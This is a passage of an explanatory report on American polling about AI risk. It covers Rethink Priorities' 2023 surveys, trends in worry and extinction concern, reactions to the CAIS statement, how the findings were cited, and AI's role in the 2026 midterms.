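Monmouth's wording probably made a bigger difference. Its interviewers said that AI is sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves", then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" such computers. That sounds like science fiction, and Elsey and Moss suggest it may bring hostile machines to mind. By April, many respondents to an online survey would have thought of ChatGPT instead. The samples may also have mattered, since Prolific users tend to see less risk in AI.

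Later polls have been closer to Monmouth's than to the April survey, whose optimism now looks like an outlier. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 25% thought AI's benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks, and 36% thought the opposite. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good. The wording changed each time, so the size of any shift since 2023 is uncertain.

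### How has daily worry changed?

Rethink Priorities repeated its worry question in June 2023 and in the first two waves of *Pulse*, its survey series.

| Survey | Not at all | Only a little | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27% | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| June 2023 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| *Pulse*, July–September 2024 | 19% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| *Pulse*, February–April 2025 | 19% | 37% | 29% | 15% |

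Worry rose, mostly between 2023 and 2024, but in early 2025 more than half of adults still worried only a little or not at all. Unlike the 2023 surveys, *Pulse* used quotas, so part of the rise might be due to a change in who answered.

Rethink Priorities sums up such changes with a measure called the probability of superiority. It is the chance that a random adult from the later survey worries more than a random adult from the earlier one, plus half the chance that the two give the same answer. If nothing has changed, it is 50%.

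Changes in worry between two surveys can be measured by the probability that a randomly chosen respondent to the later survey reported more worry than a randomly chosen respondent to the earlier one, counting ties as half. Between April and June 2023 this was 52%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Rethink Priorities reports 59% for 2025 compared with April 2023, and 51% for 2025 compared with 2024. It incorrectly explains the 59% as the share of adults who would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The figure can't be read that way because the surveys did not follow the same people and ties count as half.

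The table combines the two highest levels of worry. If each pair has one adult from 2025 and one from April 2023, the 2025 adult worries more in about 44% of pairs, the 2023 adult worries more in 27%, and the remaining 29% are ties. Adding half of the ties to the 44% gives roughly 59%, which indicates a real but modest increase in worry.

### What do Americans believe about extinction now?

YouGov has repeated its 2023 question about concern several times. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov reports that it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Concern fell between 2023 and the end of 2024 even though daily worry in Rethink Priorities' surveys was higher in 2024 than in 2023, which is another sign that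 the two questions measure different things.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which may have kept conservatives from becoming more concerned, but the poll results alone can't show why the two groups diverged.

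Making people choose between threats can understate Democrats' concern about extinction from AI. In the April survey, 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. In YouGov's three-choice question of August 2025, the figures were 12% and 18%. Democrats were much more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of their choices for AI.

Public First, whose respondents had given a median risk of 1% in March 2023, asked about extinction again for Politico in September 2026, this time with answers in words instead of percentages. The Express Tribune reports that 17% of adults thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Opinion has very likely shifted since 2023, but the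 change of format makes it impossible to say by how much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake.

In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. That is easier to agree with than YouGov's question, since a threat to survival may not end in extinction. In January 2023, Monmouth had asked a question closer to Quinnipiac's, about whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were worried, including 25% who were very worried. These two results suggest that concern rose substantially, though Quinnipiac's poll followed a run of news about rogue AI agents.

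None of these 2026 polls specified a time frame, so they don't show how many people would now call extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

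## How have the findings been used in policy debates?

Researchers and campaigners have cited the April survey, but no legislator or government agency is known to have done so. Elsey and Moss had hoped their estimates would inform policy making and advocacy.

### What did Elsey and Moss conclude about policy?

Elsey and Moss expected Americans to be broadly receptive to "well-designed government regulation" and to efforts to stop AI companies from racing recklessly. They also thought there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme stances, particularly because people expected AI to do substantial good. They were describing public opinion in April 2023, which events or campaigning could change, and took no position on what the public ought to think.

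Both conclusions go beyond the survey's questions. Elsey and Moss did not ask about competition between companies, and the most drastic measure they asked about was a pause. They also did not define "extreme". A ban on AI research presumably counts as extreme, and it was unpopular in Public First's March 2023 poll. It is less clear that a ban on superintelligence alone would be unpopular today, since a majority of likely voters supported the September 2026 bill that combined such a ban with a pause.

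The report's summary includes the point about regulation, but the warning to campaigners about extreme stances appears only in the conclusions.

### What did the press release emphasise?

On 28 September 2023, Rethink Priorities issued a press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, covering the April survey and two follow-up studies. The headline continued "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority". The release reported the pause result and several findings that made AI look less urgent, including AI's low rank among threats to humanity and the larger share of people who expected more good than harm. It left out the phrase "little mass appeal" and the caution about pseudo-opinions.

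The headline combines answers from two different groups of people. The 70% who wanted a federal regulator were surveyed in April, and the "global priority" result is the 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement in June. Nobody knows how many Americans held both views. If both estimates are right, the share could be as low as 29% (70 + 59 − 100).

The headline also replaces the risk of extinction, the subject of the CAIS statement, with "AI risk", which a reader could take to include job losses or fake videos.

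### Who has cited the survey?

In its September 2023 summary of polls, AI Impacts cited the April survey's pause result, along with other pollsters' results, to support the claim that most people favoured a pause on some AI development but not a ban.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, also cites Rethink Priorities. Its *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* gives 50% support for a pause, one point too low, and 25% opposition. It also includes the June results on the CAIS statement. It omits AI's low rank among threats and respondents' expectation that AI will do more good than harm, but also the 70% support for regulation, which would have helped PauseAI's case.

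No known bill, hearing record, agency report, newspaper article or academic paper mentions the April survey, though some may exist. Officials could have read it without citing it, but there is no known evidence that it shaped a law.

The Sanders and Casar bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, Common Dreams reports. The bill combines the two policies in the April survey, but this similarity is not evidence that the survey influenced it, because both ideas had already appeared in the open letter and Monmouth's January poll.

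### What did the public think of the CAIS statement?

Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey also asked respondents, in random order, whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and whether they supported it. Elsey and Moss's *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), published on 22 June, reported that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Adults under 25 were the most sceptical, but a majority of every age group was in favour.

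Two other pollsters tested the same statement that summer, according to AI Impacts. The last column leaves out people who took neither side.

| Poll (2023) | Agree | Disagree | Agree, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| June survey | 59% | 26% | 69% |
| YouGov, June | 55% | 18% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, July (voters) | 70% | 11% | 86% |

The AI Policy Institute surveyed only voters and asked them about many other dangers of AI in the same poll, which may have made them more likely to agree.

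Although only 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction in April, 59% agreed with the statement. These results are compatible, because a person can want governments to work on a threat without thinking it the most likely one. The word "alongside" is also vague, and some people may take it to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, while others may take it to mean only that AI belongs somewhere on the list.

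Elsey and Moss warn that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would give AI risk the same priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons. Conversely, someone who finds the comparison with nuclear war absurd might still want safety tests for AI.

### Why did some people disagree?

In a study published on 15 August 2023, Rethink Priorities looked at the reasons people gave for disagreeing with the statement. It recruited 1,101 new respondents through Prolific and asked them to explain their view in their own words. Researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could fall under several.

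| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The press release mistakenly gives 7.9% for the view that AI is not a threat yet. That figure is the share who mentioned both that view and other priorities.

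The percentages are also easy to misread. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum took the 23% to mean that only 23% of people doubted that AI was an extinction risk, and Moss corrected this. Of the people who disagreed with the statement, 23% gave this doubt as a reason. If 26% of the public disagreed, that is about 6% of the public. The number of doubters could be much higher, because the 6% includes only people who gave this as a reason for disagreeing.

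Respondents often named climate change as a more important priority. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half. The researchers had not predicted this difference, so it needs checking in a larger sample. They also caution that people may not know the real reasons for their beliefs. A campaigner who answered every objection in the table might therefore change few minds.

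### Does Rethink Priorities have an agenda?

In its list of polls, AI Impacts warns in a note on both of Rethink Priorities' 2023 surveys that the organisation may have an agenda and that its decision to release a survey may depend on the results. It includes the same note for Data for Progress. AI Impacts offers no evidence that either organisation has withheld a poll, and it describes the polls on its list as high-quality.

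Publishing only some results can mislead readers even if every published poll is sound. Suppose a pollster tries five wordings of a question and finds 44%, 48%, 50%, 53% and 58% support for a policy, an average of 50.6%. If the pollster publishes only the two highest results, readers see an average of 55.5%.

Rethink Priorities clearly cared about AI risk. Its website lists the polls with other work on AI safety, such as research on paying people to find flaws in powerful AI systems. Impala's profile, *Rethink Priorities*, lists Epoch, the Existential Risk Alliance and Apollo Research among the projects the organisation sponsored or incubated in 2023. All three work on AI or on threats to humanity's survival. The study of disagreement also includes advice on persuading the public, such as arguing that preparations for dangerous AI must begin well in advance.

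If the April survey was meant to help campaigners, it did so poorly. Elsey and Moss worded the pause question in a balanced way, found less support for a pause than YouGov had, and reported that daily worry about AI was low and that AI ranked last among the named threats. They also disclosed their funding and methods. This makes the published results more credible, though it can't show whether Rethink Priorities ran other polls and withheld them.

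The June survey gives some reason for caution because it included three further questions about AI, which Elsey and Moss said they were withholding "for private analyses". They were open about this, and there are innocent reasons to do it, but readers can't tell whether the answers would have changed the overall findings. Elsey and Moss described the poll as partly about AI risk's "importance as a policy issue". Apart from the CAIS statement, the published results contain nothing on that subject, so one of the missing questions may have been about salience.

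### Does majority support put pressure on politicians?

Politicians risk little by ignoring opinions that don't affect how people vote. In September 2023, AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows that people can believe AI is a grave threat without treating it as a political priority. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

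| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction unlikely, or not sure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Most of the few voters who gave AI high priority therefore seem to have had other reasons for doing so, although rounding makes the small figures imprecise.

A voter whose top two issues are the cost of living and health care may still care a good deal about a third, so "don't care" is too strong. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the importance voters give AI could change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

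Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages might raise the salience of AI. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. They then showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages each and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

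The method only measures how messages compare with each other, so the extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still come last. Nobody checked whether any message led people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations, but they take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to find that messages about it do poorly.

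### Did AI matter in the 2026 midterms?

Polls gave very different figures for AI's influence on votes in the November 2026 elections. The founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, told a webinar that it had found AI was what drove the vote for just 1% of people (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

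Both figures can be right, because a voter can call several issues a major factor, while Cygnal's figure seems to reflect only the issue that mattered most. The 56% also includes people who were thinking mainly of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters complained about electricity bills and water use, though the law professor Nathaniel Persily, a participant in the webinar, thought wider anxieties about AI also contributed. These results give little indication of how many people would vote for a pause or an AI regulator.

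It is also unclear how many votes the issue moved between parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data centre backed Democrats, but some would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for their own party.

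Spending by campaign groups is also hard to interpret. According to Gage, groups that favour stricter rules for AI spent $44.4 million and groups backed by the technology industry spent $27.9 million. Two of the pro-regulation groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But the Democrats won by a landslide, so some of those candidates might have lost anyway.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

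Politicians may act on AI even if the issue changed few votes. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, interprets the election results as support for limits on AI. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely because of who won.
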